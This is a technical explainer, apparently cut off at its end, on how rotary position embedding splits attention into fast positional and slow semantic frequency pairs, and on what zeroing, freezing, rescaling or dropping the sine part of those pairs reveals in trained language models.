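# Ablating rotary position embedding frequency bands to separate positional from semantic attention

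## How does rotary position embedding create fast and slow pairs?

Most current large language models represent word order with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of numbers inside the model by angles that grow with the token's position in the text. Some pairs rotate quickly and others very slowly. One hypothesis is that, in trained models, the fast pairs carry local positional patterns, such as attention to the previous token, while the slow pairs carry content matching over long distances.

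Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* after studying the open model Gemma 7B. *WavePrune* (2026), a proposal for trimming attention, repeats it as established.

Ablation, which means removing a part and seeing what fails, suits the hypothesis because each pair adds its own term to the score that decides how much one token attends to another. An experimenter can therefore delete some terms and leave the others alone. If the hypothesis is right, deleting fast pairs should break attention to the previous token but leave long-range recall intact, and deleting slow pairs should do the reverse. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) uses this design, zeroing slow dimensions and, as a control, the same number of fast or random ones.

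### Attention in brief

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each. An attention head is a small unit that moves information between tokens. From each token's vector, the head computes three shorter vectors: a query, which describes what kind of token would be relevant to this one; a key, which describes what this token can provide; and a value, which is the information to pass on. The head takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of that token and each earlier one, then divides each result by √d, where d is the number of dimensions in a query or key, to get a logit. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that sum to one. The head then outputs the weighted average of the values.

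Softmax exponentiates the logits, so a key whose logit is 5 higher than another's gets about 150 times the weight. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the weights unchanged. A rotary pair can therefore contribute a large amount to every logit without affecting attention, if that amount is the same for every key.

A plain dot product doesn't depend on token order. If the earlier tokens are shuffled, each one keeps its logit, at least in the first layer. Attention with no positional encoding is called NoPE. NoPE models can still learn some information about order indirectly, because each token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens. A hybrid called p-RoPE rotates only the fastest fraction p of the pairs.

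### The rotation

Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, wanted a logit that depends on the content of two tokens and on the distance between them, and on nothing else about their positions. Their solution is easiest to see with a single pair of dimensions. Treat the two numbers $(x_1, x_2)$ as an arrow in a plane. For a token at position $p$, turn the arrow by the angle $p\omega$, where $\omega$ is a fixed frequency in radians per token:

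$$(x_1,\ x_2) \;\rightarrow\; (x_1\cos p\omega - x_2\sin p\omega,\;\; x_1\sin p\omega + x_2\cos p\omega)$$

Both the query and the key are rotated this way. Rotation doesn't change an arrow's length, and the dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. If the query is at position $i$ and the key is at position $j$, the query turns by $i\omega$ and the key by $j\omega$, so the angle between them changes by $(i-j)\omega$. Moving both tokens a thousand positions later leaves $i-j$ unchanged, so their dot product stays the same.

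A head with $d$ dimensions has $d/2$ such pairs, and pair $n$ rotates at the frequency

$$\omega_n = b^{-2n/d}, \qquad n = 0, 1, \dots, d/2 - 1.$$

The constant $b$ is the base, which Su and colleagues set to 10,000. Write $m = i - j$ for the distance between the tokens, and $\varphi_n$ for the direction of the query's arrow minus that of the key's arrow before any rotation. The logit is then a sum with one term per pair:

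$$S(m) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{n} |q_n|\,|k_n| \cos(\varphi_n + m\,\omega_n)$$

The lengths $|q_n|$ and $|k_n|$ and the angle $\varphi_n$ come from the two tokens' vectors. Distance enters only through $m\omega_n$.

Implementations differ in which dimensions they pair. The original formulation pairs neighbouring dimensions. Others, such as the one described in *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), split the vector into two halves and pair each dimension in the first half with the one at the same position in the second. With 128 dimensions, counting from 0, pair 5 is dimensions 10 and 11 under the first convention and dimensions 5 and 69 under the second. Using the wrong convention to ablate pair 5 would remove one dimension from each of two other pairs and leave pair 5 intact.

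### A worked example

With $d = 128$, there are 64 pairs. The table shows five of them at the original base and at 500,000, which *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists as the base for Meta's Llama 3 8B. The wavelength, $2\pi/\omega_n$, is the number of tokens over which a pair makes one full turn.

| Pair | Radians per token, b = 10,000 | Wavelength in tokens | Radians per token, b = 500,000 | Wavelength in tokens |
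|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.3 | 1 | 6.3 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 63 | 0.038 | 167 |
| 32 | 0.01 | 628 | 0.0014 | about 4,400 |
| 48 | 0.001 | about 6,300 | 0.000053 | about 118,000 |
| 63 | 0.000115 | about 54,000 | 0.0000025 | about 2.6 million |

Pair 0 turns one radian per token for any base, because any base raised to the power zero is 1. A larger base slows every later pair, with the greatest effect on pair 63, which becomes almost fifty times slower. Wu, Du and Peng (2026) calculate in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* that, with the Llama 3 settings, the fastest pair makes about 5,215 full turns over 32,768 tokens, while the slowest makes about a hundredth of a turn.

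At base 10,000, each wavelength is about 15% longer than the one before, with no break in the pattern, so separating fast pairs from slow ones requires choosing a cutoff. One option is to compare a pair's wavelength with the distance between tokens. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) counts a pair as coherent at a given distance if it has not yet completed a full turn there. With 128 dimensions and a base of 10 million, about 53 of the 64 pairs are coherent at 100 tokens and only about 30 at 32,000. By this measure, a pair in the middle of the range can be slow for matching words within a paragraph but fast for matching them across a book.

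A pair's speed can also be judged against the training length, the longest sequence used in training. *LeRoPE* (Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that the slowest pairs typically do not complete a full turn within this length. *CoPE* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) counts 29 such pairs out of 64 in Llama 3 8B, whose training length was 8,192 tokens. The same calculation gives 18 for Llama 2, which has a base of 10,000 and a training length of 4,096. Llama 3 has a larger share of these pairs despite its longer training length because its base is 50 times as large.

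### What the geometry predicts

If a key moves one token further away and nothing else changes, the term of pair $n$ can change by at most $2\sin(\omega_n/2)$ times its maximum size. This limit is 96% for pair 0 and about 0.01% for pair 63 at base 10,000.

If a query and a key point the same way before rotation, so that $\varphi_n = 0$, the cosine of pair 0 is 1, 0.54, −0.42 and −0.99 at distances of 0, 1, 2 and 3 tokens. The cosine of pair 63 is still 0.99 at a distance of 1,000 tokens and 0.89 at 4,096.

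A fast pair's score changes at every step, so it can distinguish the previous token from the one before that. But it is poorly suited to finding a name somewhere in the last few thousand tokens, because its score depends on the name's exact position. A slow pair gives nearly the same score at any distance within reach, so it can match the name wherever it is but can hardly distinguish neighboring positions. The naive hypothesis is therefore that fast pairs serve positional attention, which depends on where a token is regardless of its content, and slow pairs serve semantic attention, which depends on what a token represents, at any position.

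Barbero and colleagues compare the contribution of the fastest pairs to random noise, and Wu, Du and Peng make the comparison more exact. They prove, within a stated tolerance, that for any fixed query and key, the sum of the fast terms has a mean close to zero and a variance of about half the sum of their squared sizes as the distance varies over a long window. They do not prove that the fluctuations follow a bell curve, which is an approximation. The fast terms resemble noise only across thousands of distances, though; at a distance of exactly one token they are perfectly predictable, and an attention head can use that.

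The geometry limits what each pair can do, but training sets the lengths and the angles $\varphi_n$, which determine how a model uses the pairs. A model could shrink the fast pairs until they contribute little to the attention score. It could also use a slow pair to measure rough distance. If the query and key start a quarter turn apart, the term of pair 63 goes from 0 to −0.46 times its maximum over 4,096 tokens. Only experiments on trained models can show whether they use the pairs in these ways.

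Much of that work studies a few recognisable types of head. A previous-token head attends to the token before the current one and copies information from it. An induction head continues repeated sequences. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head attends to the earlier B and makes B more likely as the next token. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how induction heads depend on previous-token heads. A previous-token head marks B with the information that A came before it, and the induction head uses that mark to find B. An induction head therefore matches content over a distance, but that content includes positional information from another head.

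A retrieval head attends to a needed fact far back in the context so that the model can copy it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, find these heads with a needle test, in which the model must repeat a sentence hidden in a long irrelevant text. They score each head by the share of the hidden sentence's tokens that the model produced while the head attended most strongly to that same token in the hidden sentence. At most about 5% of heads score above their threshold of 0.1. A long-context version of Llama 2 7B scored 63.6 on the test with the 20 highest-scoring heads switched off, compared with 94.7 with 20 random heads switched off.

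### Does attention decay with distance?

This account of fast and slow pairs conflicts with a common belief that RoPE makes attention fade as tokens get further apart. If it always did, local attention would need no special fast pairs, and slow pairs would have trouble matching distant tokens. Su and colleagues presented the decay as an advantage of the method, since distant words should have less to do with each other. *Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026), which studies models that take both images and text, still claims that RoPE "strictly" reduces attention with distance, and uses this to explain why such models gradually attend less to an image during a long answer.

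The proof in *RoFormer* supports a weaker claim, that the absolute value of the unscaled sum is at most the product of two factors. One factor depends on the query and key, and the other depends on distance and tends to fall as distance grows. The logit itself need not fall with distance, because it can be far below this bound at short range and rise towards it at longer range.

Barbero and colleagues tried two simple cases. In the first, every entry of every query and key is 1. All the arrows are then equally long and every $\varphi_n$ is zero, so the logit is proportional to the sum of cosines, $\sum_n \cos(m\omega_n)$. At distance zero every cosine is 1. As the distance grows, the pairs go out of step, starting with the fastest, and the logit decays. In the second case, they drew the entries at random from a normal distribution. The expected logit is then zero at every distance, because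 a random vector of this kind has the same distribution after rotation, so there is no decay. An average of zero could hide decay in individual cases, but no clear decay appeared when they drew a single random query and a single random key and repeated them at every position.

The effect of rotation depends on the starting angle $\varphi_n$. If the query and key arrows start out aligned, rotation can only lower their contribution to the logit, and if they start out opposed, it can only raise it. Some papers, including *CoPE*, omit the starting angle and write the logit as a sum of plain cosines, which implicitly assumes that the arrows start out aligned.

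Barbero and colleagues also prove that a head's attention can peak at any chosen distance $r$. If the key is the query rotated by $r$ steps, then $\varphi_n = -r\omega_n$ and each cosine becomes $\cos((m-r)\omega_n)$. The cosines all equal 1 at $m = r$ and at no other distance. If every position has this same key, the one $r$ tokens back gets the most attention, whether $r$ is 1 or 5,000.

Queries and keys in trained models differ from both the all-ones case and the random one. In *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*, Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and OLMo 7B, a head's queries form one tight cluster and its keys another, roughly on opposite sides of the origin. Their average dot product is negative even before rotation. Rotation lowers it further as the text gets longer, and it does not rise again until the text exceeds the training length. This decline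 depends on where training has placed the clusters, and it is an average over all keys, most of which the head has no reason to attend to.

A narrower kind of decay does survive. Men and colleagues ask how far a key that matches the query outscores a random key at the same distance. They assume that all components of the vectors are independent and have the same standard deviation σ, and that the matching key equals the query plus a little noise. The expected lead, before division by √d, is then

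$$2\sigma^2 \sum_n \cos(m\,\omega_n),$$

the same sum as in the all-ones case, which makes sense, since a matching key is an aligned key. The lead shrinks with distance. With a very small base it even turns negative at some distances, so that random keys outscore matching ones. A larger base slows the loss.

The assumption of equal spread matters because it gives every pair the same weight in the logit. A head with most of its length in the slow pairs would keep its lead over much longer distances.

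## How are positional and semantic attention told apart, and which frequencies does each use?

It is easy to measure how much of a head's length is in the slow pairs, but harder to show that the head matches content, because one attention pattern often fits two explanations. A head that attends from "true" to "not" in "is not true" may attend to negations or to whatever word comes just before. To find out which, one can move "not" and see whether the attention moves with it.

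### Shuffling the keys

Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, turn this idea into a pair of definitions. They call semantic attention "symbolic". Fix a query and shuffle the keys of the tokens before it among their positions. The head acts positionally if the logits stay put, so that each position keeps its logit whichever key now occupies it. It acts symbolically if the logits move with the keys. Write $L(k, j)$ for the logit that the query gives to token $k$'s key when that key stands at position $j$. Then the head is

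- positional if $L(k, j) = L(k', j)$ for every position $j$ and any two tokens $k$ and $k'$;
- symbolic if $L(k, j) = L(k, j')$ for every token $k$ and any two positions $j$ and $j'$.

Suppose the words red, green and blue are at positions 1 to 3, and the query is at position 4. Head A attends more to recent positions, head B attends more to the word red, and head C sums the logits of A and B.

| Keys in order | Logits of head A | Logits of head B | Logits of head C |
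|---|---|---|---|
| red, green, blue | 0, 1, 4 | 4, 0, 1 | 4, 1, 5 |
| blue, red, green | 0, 1, 4 | 1, 4, 0 | 1, 5, 4 |

Head A is positional, since its logits are the same in both rows. Head B is symbolic, since its logits are 4 for red, 0 for green and 1 for blue in either order. Head C is not positional, because its logits changed with the shuffle, and not symbolic, because red's logit rose from 4 to 5 when red moved one place to the right.

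A NoPE head is symbolic on every text because position never enters its logits. A very slow rotary pair behaves almost the same way at short range, so slow rotation is nearly enough for symbolic behaviour. Fast rotation makes sharp positional behaviour possible, but it isn't sufficient by itself. Training must also give all the tokens nearly the same key in that pair, so that only the rotation distinguishes them.

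### Why only flat attention can be both

A head that met both definitions would give all earlier tokens equal weight. For example, the logit of red at position 1 would equal that of green at position 2. Replacing red with green at position 1 wouldn't change the logit, because the head is positional, and then moving green to position 2 wouldn't change it either, because the head is symbolic. The same argument works for any other two logits.

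Real heads meet the definitions only roughly, so Urrutia and colleagues prove a version that allows for error. Let $D_{\text{pos}}$ be the squared change in a position's logit when another token's key takes it over, averaged over all shuffles and positions. Let $D_{\text{sym}}$ be the squared change in a key's logit when it moves to another position, averaged in the same way. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{logits}) \;\le\; D_{\text{pos}} + D_{\text{sym}},$$

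where the variance is taken over the earlier tokens. The proof follows the two steps above. The difference between any two logits is the sum of a change of token and a change of position, and the square of a sum $x + y$ is at most $2x^2 + 2y^2$. For head A, the variance is 2.9, $D_{\text{pos}}$ is 0 and $D_{\text{sym}}$ is 5.8. If both averages are small, the logits have little spread, and attention over the earlier tokens is nearly uniform.

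The theorem excludes the logit between the current token and itself. A head that put 99% of its attention on the current token and spread the rest evenly would count as both positional and symbolic, even though its overall attention is not uniform.

### Scoring heads in trained models

Urrutia and colleagues test trained models with simple swaps rather than every possible order, since even ten tokens have more than 3.6 million orders. The prompt contains 256 sentences such as "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about one person's favourite colour. They pick nine evenly spaced sentences and swap them two at a time. For each swap, they record the attention from the prompt's last token to each of the two sentence positions, averaged over the tokens there.

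They score these averages with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional. The positional score is the similarity between the two averages after the swap and the two before it. The symbolic score is calculated the same way, but with the earlier averages in reverse order. A head's final scores are averages over the swaps, weighted toward swaps between sentences that had received very different amounts of attention.

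Suppose one sentence gets an average attention weight of 0.05 and another gets 0.01. If attention follows the sentences perfectly, swapping them changes the weights at their two positions from 0.05 and 0.01 to 0.01 and 0.05. The symbolic score is 1, but the positional score is 0.38 rather than 0 because attention weights are never negative. If the weights are 0.02 and 0.01 instead, the positional score rises to 0.8, even though attention is still perfectly symbolic. A high score on one scale is therefore weak evidence for that kind of attention unless the score on the other is low.

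In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers of eight heads, early heads tend to score as positional and late ones as symbolic. The two scores are negatively correlated across heads, as expected from the theorem. They also depend on which of the 256 sentences the question concerns. Symbolic behaviour predominates when it is the first, and positional behaviour gradually takes over as the relevant sentence moves towards the end. The label "positional head" therefore describes how a head behaved on a particular prompt, and the same head may be labelled differently on another.

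The logit is a sum with one term per rotary pair, so Urrutia and colleagues also score each pair separately, as if it were its own head. In Gemma 2 2B, slow pairs score as symbolic and moderately fast pairs as positional. The fastest pairs score high on both scales in some heads. Urrutia and colleagues give no numerical cutoffs for these ranges. They ran the same analysis on two sizes of Llama 3.2 and two of Qwen 2, and plotted the scores by frequency for six heads in each model.

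One head in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B shows how the pairs combine. Its keys have most of their length in the slowest pairs, which push the head towards symbolic behaviour. They also have some length in a wide range of intermediate pairs, which push it towards positional behaviour. Overall, the head scores fairly high on both scales.

The theorem implies that a head with high scores on both scales attends nearly uniformly, and the plots for this head do look flat at the fastest frequencies. The fastest pairs could still have an effect that the scores miss. A sentence like the one about Alice is roughly six tokens long, and pair 0 makes a full turn in 6.3 tokens, so averaging over the sentence removes most of that pair's token-to-token effect. The scores also cover only attention from the end of the prompt to earlier sentences. A previous-token head would spend nearly all its attention inside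 the question, where the experiment moves nothing, so its scores would come from the small remainder. "Positional" in this experiment means favouring some region of a long text, so the results are relevant to long-range matching, but hardly at all to the local patterns that the hypothesis assigns to fast pairs.

### When content already includes position

The experiment also departs from the definition by swapping sentences in the text instead of shuffling key vectors, so the model recomputes every key. This makes no difference in the first layer, where a key depends only on its own token. In later layers, a key can contain any information that earlier layers added to the token's vector, including the token's position.

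A NoPE head in a late layer could attend to a mark meaning "near the start of the text", which earlier layers have attached to the opening sentences. By the definition, this head is symbolic, as every NoPE head is. But if an experimenter swaps an opening sentence with a later one, the earlier layers attach the mark to the sentence that is now near the start. Attention stays at the same position, so the head scores as positional. This case is plausible because stacked layers can recover position, according to a proof cited by Barbero and colleagues. They prove that a single NoPE head cannot reliably attend to the previous token, but they do not claim this for several heads in sequence.

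Swapping text is the harder test for slow pairs to pass, because it would expose a pair that responded mostly to positional marks of this kind. The slow pairs still scored as symbolic, which is decent evidence that in this task they respond to something that travels with the sentence. It is less clear whether that something is free of positional information. Each sentence moves as a unit, so a key recording that "Red" came shortly after "Alice" moves with it and counts as content. Induction heads depend on this sort of information.

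### How long are the arrows?

A pair's scores describe how it would behave alone, not how much it contributes to the head's total. Barbero and colleagues had earlier estimated that contribution from the lengths of the pair's query and key vectors. The pair's term equals the product of these lengths times a cosine. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of the lengths is therefore the most the pair can add or subtract, before division by √d, whatever the distance between the tokens.

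In Gemma 7B, where each head has 128 pairs, they averaged these lengths over ten Shakespeare quotations and over the 16 heads of each layer. The slowest pairs had the longest arrows on average in every layer. Fast pairs had arrows of noticeable length mainly in the first and last layers. Two heads in the first layer stood out for using fast pairs, and both were positional. The maps were very similar for prompts in Italian, Chinese and Python, and for sums with large integers.

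Value vectors, which RoPE does not rotate, showed no such concentration. Barbero and colleagues conclude that rotation causes the concentration, and that training shrinks the faster pairs because their contributions are mostly too erratic to be useful.

Barbero and colleagues found the same preference for slow pairs in Llama 3.1 8B, where the long vectors begin at about pair 40 of 64. With a base of 500,000, that pair turns about 0.0003 radians per token. The paper gives 0.0001, which looks like an arithmetic error. In Gemma 7B, with a base of 10,000, the long vectors begin at about 0.0006 radians per token. Although the bases differ by a factor of 50, the speeds differ by a factor of only about two, so training seems to select pairs by speed rather than index.

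Within the slow range, individual heads concentrate their length in narrow bands of one or a few pairs. Oka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency Bands in RoPE*, found such bands in Llama, Qwen3 and Phi-3 models too. In each of five models, the average place of a head's longest pair, taken over all heads and layers, fell between 57% and 91% of the way from the fastest pair to the slowest.

Barbero and colleagues suspect that the bands match queries to keys by meaning, but the band they examined most closely does something simpler. It is a slow pair that makes about a quarter turn over Gemma 7B's full context of 8,000 tokens. It belongs to a head that attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the special marker that opens every text. Fast pairs appear to detect the apostrophe.

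In this pair, every ordinary token has roughly the same query, (−4.1, 11.3), and roughly the same key, (11.2, −3.5). Their dot product before rotation is −85.5, while the same query with the opening marker's key, (−2.5, 1.3), gives +24.9. Dividing the gap of about 110 by √256 = 16 gives the marker a logit lead of 6.9, which multiplies its weight about a thousandfold relative to any ordinary token. The pair separates the marker from all other tokens but does not distinguish ordinary words from one another. This fits the permutation definition of symbolic attention quite well, but it is far from matching meanings. Since the marker always comes first, observing the head on normal text would not show whether it attends to the marker itself or to the first position.

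A long vector is therefore weak evidence of what a pair is for, and it does not establish that the head needs the pair. Adding the same amount to every key's score does not change the softmax output, so the −85.5 does not affect how ordinary tokens compare with one another. Two large terms can also cancel, and a small term can decide between two keys whose scores are otherwise equal. Barbero and colleagues point out that the vectors for pairs in the middle of the range, though short, are not zero and may play a role.

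Position, rather than meaning, could also explain the concentration at slow pairs. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) attributes the bands in the middle-to-slow range to the training text, in which words depend on one another at many distances. On this account, training favours frequencies that suit those distances, so a slow band could reflect the distance a positional pattern spans.

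### Frequency Entropy

Studies have reached conflicting conclusions about fast and slow pairs. Oka, Hanafusa and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile them with a new measure in *Probing Rotary Position Embeddings Through Frequency Entropy*. The same two lead authors and their colleagues describe the conflict in a companion paper in Japanese, *周波数エントロピーによる位置埋込みの解明* (岡, 花房 and colleagues, 2026). They read Barbero and colleagues as finding that fast pairs matter and slow ones are unnecessary, and Chiang and Yogatama (2025), in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, as finding that models leave fast pairs unused. They also cite 2024 work by Hong and colleagues that links slow pairs to long-distance dependencies. They think the conflict comes from dividing pairs too crudely into fast and slow.

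Frequency Entropy describes how the length of a pair's arrow varies along a text. For each pair, 岡 and colleagues record the length of the query arrow at 4,096 successive positions. A Fourier transform then breaks this series into waves and gives the power $S_k$ of each one. These waves describe the ups and downs in length, and their frequencies have nothing to do with the speed at which the pair rotates. Dividing each power by the total gives shares $p_k$ that sum to one, and the entropy is

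$$H = -\frac{1}{\log_2 K}\sum_{k} p_k \log_2 p_k,$$

where $K$ is the number of waves. It runs from 0, when a single wave has all the power, to 1, when the power is spread evenly, as in noise.

The measure has two versions. SequenceFE transforms the whole series and leaves out its constant part, so a low value means that the length rises and falls regularly. SpectrumFE averages the power over overlapping windows of 1,024 positions and keeps the constant part. A length that hardly varies has nearly all its power in the constant part, so its value is low. In Llama 4 Scout, the lowest SpectrumFE values coincided with the bands of long arrows. But the measure detects steadiness. Dividing by the total power removes all information about size, so an arrow that was always short would also score low.

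Llama 4 Scout is a useful test case because it has both RoPE and NoPE layers. 岡 and colleagues found bands in the queries and keys of both, with more in the NoPE layers. This complicates the argument from value vectors, because NoPE layers have no fast or slow pairs. Rotation may therefore determine where the bands lie without causing them.

Only the RoPE layers had pairs whose lengths oscillated regularly. This is puzzling because rotating a pair does not change its length. Earlier layers may have written a periodic signal into the token vectors, but then we might expect it in NoPE layers too. Another possibility is that the measured lengths combined dimensions from two different rotary pairs after rotation, an easy mistake because implementations pair dimensions differently. Lengths computed that way would oscillate only in RoPE layers. Gemma 2 showed bands but no regular oscillation.

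岡 and colleagues multiplied the queries and keys of selected pairs by a factor between 0 and 1 in Llama 4 Scout, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B, without retraining. They then measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. Shrinking the pairs with a SpectrumFE below 0.2, which they identify with the bands, raised perplexity. Shrinking those above 0.4 made almost no difference. Shrinking the rhythmic pairs, which have a SequenceFE below 0.6, lowered perplexity slightly, most clearly in Llama 4.

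They then set the factor to 0.1 for both of the apparently redundant groups, which leaves 1% of each pair's contribution to the logit. Scores on three benchmarks barely changed. The largest change was a gain for Llama 4, from 60.05 to 60.81 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Llama 3's scores stayed the same to two decimal places, which suggests that few of its pairs met the thresholds or that those pairs contributed almost nothing.

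The rise in perplexity is better evidence than any map of vector lengths that models depend on their frequency bands, but it doesn't show what they use them for. Removing a band that keeps a head's attention on the beginning-of-sequence token would raise perplexity just as much as removing one that matches words by meaning.

The bands sit at different pairs in different layers, and Oka, Saito and colleagues conclude that earlier studies disagreed because they looked at different layers. This probably explains less of the disagreement than they suggest. Barbero and colleagues trained models that kept the slowest pairs but did not rotate them, so their result is that slow pairs can do without rotation. Chiang and Yogatama's title restricts their claim to long-distance retrieval, where fast pairs should be of little use on almost any account. And despite the variation between layers, the bands'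 average position was in the slower half of the range in all five models that Oka's team measured.

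## What does each way of perturbing a frequency band remove?

Studies of fast and slow pairs also disagree because "removing" a frequency can mean several operations. Chiang and Yogatama set the chosen dimensions to zero. In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep the vectors and only stop their rotation, though they also call this removing frequencies and, once, setting them to zero.

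The difference shows up in the term that one rotary pair adds to the logit when the key is $r$ tokens back. With a single amplitude $A$ standing for the two arrows' lengths and the division by √d, the term is

$$t(r) = A\cos(\varphi + \omega r).$$

Content sets both $A$ and the starting angle $\varphi$, so, as *TriAttention* (2026) stresses, they vary from token to token. The same term can also be written as a cosine part and a sine part, which is where the derivation in *Phase-Aligned RoPE for Mixed-Resolution Diffusion Transformer* (2025) starts:

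$$t(r) = (A\cos\varphi)\cos\omega r \;-\; (A\sin\varphi)\sin\omega r.$$

The factor $A\cos\varphi$ is the pair's ordinary dot product, the score it would give in NoPE attention.

Two invented pairs, both with $A = 5$, show what each intervention does. The slow pair turns 0.0001 radians per token and belongs to a retrieval head. The needle's key is 1,000 tokens back and aligned with the query ($\varphi = 0$), while a distractor's key is 10 tokens back and a quarter turn from the query. The fast pair turns one radian per token and belongs to a previous-token head. All keys in this pair have $\varphi = -1$, so the term peaks at a distance of one token.

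| Intervention | The term becomes | Slow pair: needle's lead over the distractor | Fast pair: previous token's lead over the current one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $A\cos(\varphi+\omega r)$ | 4.98 | 2.30 |
| Zeroing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Freezing | $A\cos\varphi$ | 5.00 | 0 |
| Rescaling by ½ | $\tfrac12 A\cos(\varphi+\omega r)$ | 2.49 | 1.15 |
| Dropping the sine part | $A\cos\varphi\cos\omega r$ | 4.98 | −1.24 |

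### Zeroing, freezing and rescaling

Zeroing deletes the content match and the positional signal together, so a failure after zeroing doesn't show which of them the head needed.

Freezing a pair sets its frequency $\omega$ to zero, so the pair scores every key as if it were at the query's position. *AdaRoPE* (2026) points out that freezing all pairs gives NoPE and freezing some gives partial RoPE. Freezing changes a pair's term by at most $2A\,|\sin(\omega r/2)|$, where $\omega$ is the original frequency, so the change is tiny for a slow enough pair. In OLMo-2 7B, whose base is 500,000, the eight slowest of the 64 pairs rotate by less than 3 degrees over 4,096 tokens, and freezing them changes their terms by at most about 4% of the amplitude. Retrieval would almost certainly survive that whatever the pairs were for, so the result would be very weak evidence about their function. Freezing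 is informative only for pairs that rotate substantially over the distances in the task.

In the example, freezing the fast pair has the same effect as zeroing it. All the keys are identical in that pair, so the frozen term is the same for every key and cancels in the softmax. Cheng and colleagues study heads that attend at a fixed distance, where the queries, the keys or both hardly vary between tokens. Where the keys hardly vary, freezing the pair and zeroing it should give nearly the same attention, which makes the paper's wording less of a problem than it might be.

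Shi, Yin and Li (2026), in *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling*, apply zeroing and freezing to one pair at a time and compare the results. They take a head's attention weights $p$ before the change and $p'$ after it, and compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence

$$\frac{1}{\ln 2}\left[\tfrac12 \sum_j p_j \ln\frac{p_j}{m_j} + \tfrac12 \sum_j p'_j \ln\frac{p'_j}{m_j}\right], \qquad m = \tfrac12(p+p').$$

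The score is 0 if nothing changed and approaches 1 if the weight moved to entirely different keys. If the weights on two keys change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 each, the score is about 0.15. A pair that scores high when zeroed and low when frozen contributes to attention in a way that hardly depends on its rotation. Shi and colleagues average the scores over the last 128 positions of 100 long book excerpts. They hold everything else in the model fixed, so the scores measure changes in one head's attention, not whether the model's answer would change.

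Rescaling keeps the balance between the cosine and sine parts and changes only how much the pair contributes to the attention score. Multiplying both the query and the key by a factor multiplies the pair's term by the square of that factor. Wu, Du and Peng weaken or freeze fast pairs for tasks where they expect distance to disrupt the ranking of keys, and strengthen them for tasks that require telling neighbouring positions apart. Strengthening is useful as evidence because damage alone can't produce a gain.

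### Dropping the sine part

Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, deletes only the sine part. This leaves the average of $t(r)$ and $t(-r)$, so a key would get the same score at a given distance ahead of the query as behind it. That symmetry does no harm by itself, because language models don't attend to later tokens, but the deletion also moves the peak, which does. In the example, the fast pair's terms at distances of 0, 1 and 2 tokens change from 2.70, 5.00 and 2.70 to 2.70, 1.46 and −1.12, so the head now favours the current token.

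Li tried this on every head of three models. In Pythia-410m, changing the strongest previous-token head did the most damage, raising the loss on repeated sequences from 0.52 to 2.24. This shows that the head needs rotation, but not which speeds it needs, because Li changed all of a head's rotary pairs at once.

### Restricting frequencies during training

All of these interventions act on a trained model, but if the restriction applies during training, $A$ and $\varphi$ can adapt to it. Li also trained small two-layer models from scratch, penalising the sine part until none was left. All five runs learned the task but took about 1.4 times as long as unrestricted runs. In their previous-token heads, cosines alone produced a peak one token back, which is possible if some pairs contribute negatively.

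An ablation therefore shows what a trained model relies on, and restricted training shows whether another solution exists. A trained model can rely on a pair that it could have learned to do without. The replacement may be worse in ways that a short test misses. Wertheimer and colleagues suspect that models trained with too few fast pairs learn to infer position from a gradual drift in their vectors, which stops working in longer texts.

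### Predictions

The table treats the hypothesis as two claims, that slow pairs are semantic and that fast pairs are positional.

| Intervention | Retrieval | Previous-token attention | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero slow pairs | breaks | survives | Retrieval survives with most retrieval heads ablated |
| Freeze slow pairs | survives | survives | Retrieval breaks, so it needs slow rotation |
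| Zero fast pairs | survives | breaks | Previous-token heads keep their pattern, or retrieval breaks |
| Freeze fast pairs | survives | breaks | The same |
| Drop the sine part of fast pairs | survives | moves to the current token | The peak stays one token back |
| Train without slow rotation | develops | develops | The model never retrieves well |
| Train without fast rotation | develops | develops late or by other means | Previous-token heads form as easily as usual |

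The claim that slow pairs carry semantic content needs two results from the same pairs in the same heads: zeroing the pairs breaks retrieval, and freezing them spares it. Either result alone is weak evidence, because zeroing could break retrieval even if slow pairs tracked only distance, and freezing would spare it even if they did nothing. So far the zeroing prediction has more support. Zeroing slow pairs in retrieval heads damages recall in several models, but freezing one fairly slow band in a small model also hurt performance on some retrieval tasks.

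The prediction that retrieval survives without fast pairs also depends on where the experimenter removes them. In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram hides a passphrase of five random characters. After finding the first character, a model still has to produce the rest, and it may do this with induction heads, which depend on previous-token heads. Zeroing fast pairs throughout the model could therefore ruin the answer even if the model still found the passphrase. It is safer to zero them only in retrieval heads, or to score the first token of the answer separately.

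### Which numbers form a pair, and which pairs form a band

In models that pair dimension $j$ with $j + d/2$, the last 16 of 128 stored dimensions are the second dimensions of pairs 48 to 63. Zeroing them removes one dimension from each of these 16 pairs instead of removing the eight slowest pairs entirely.

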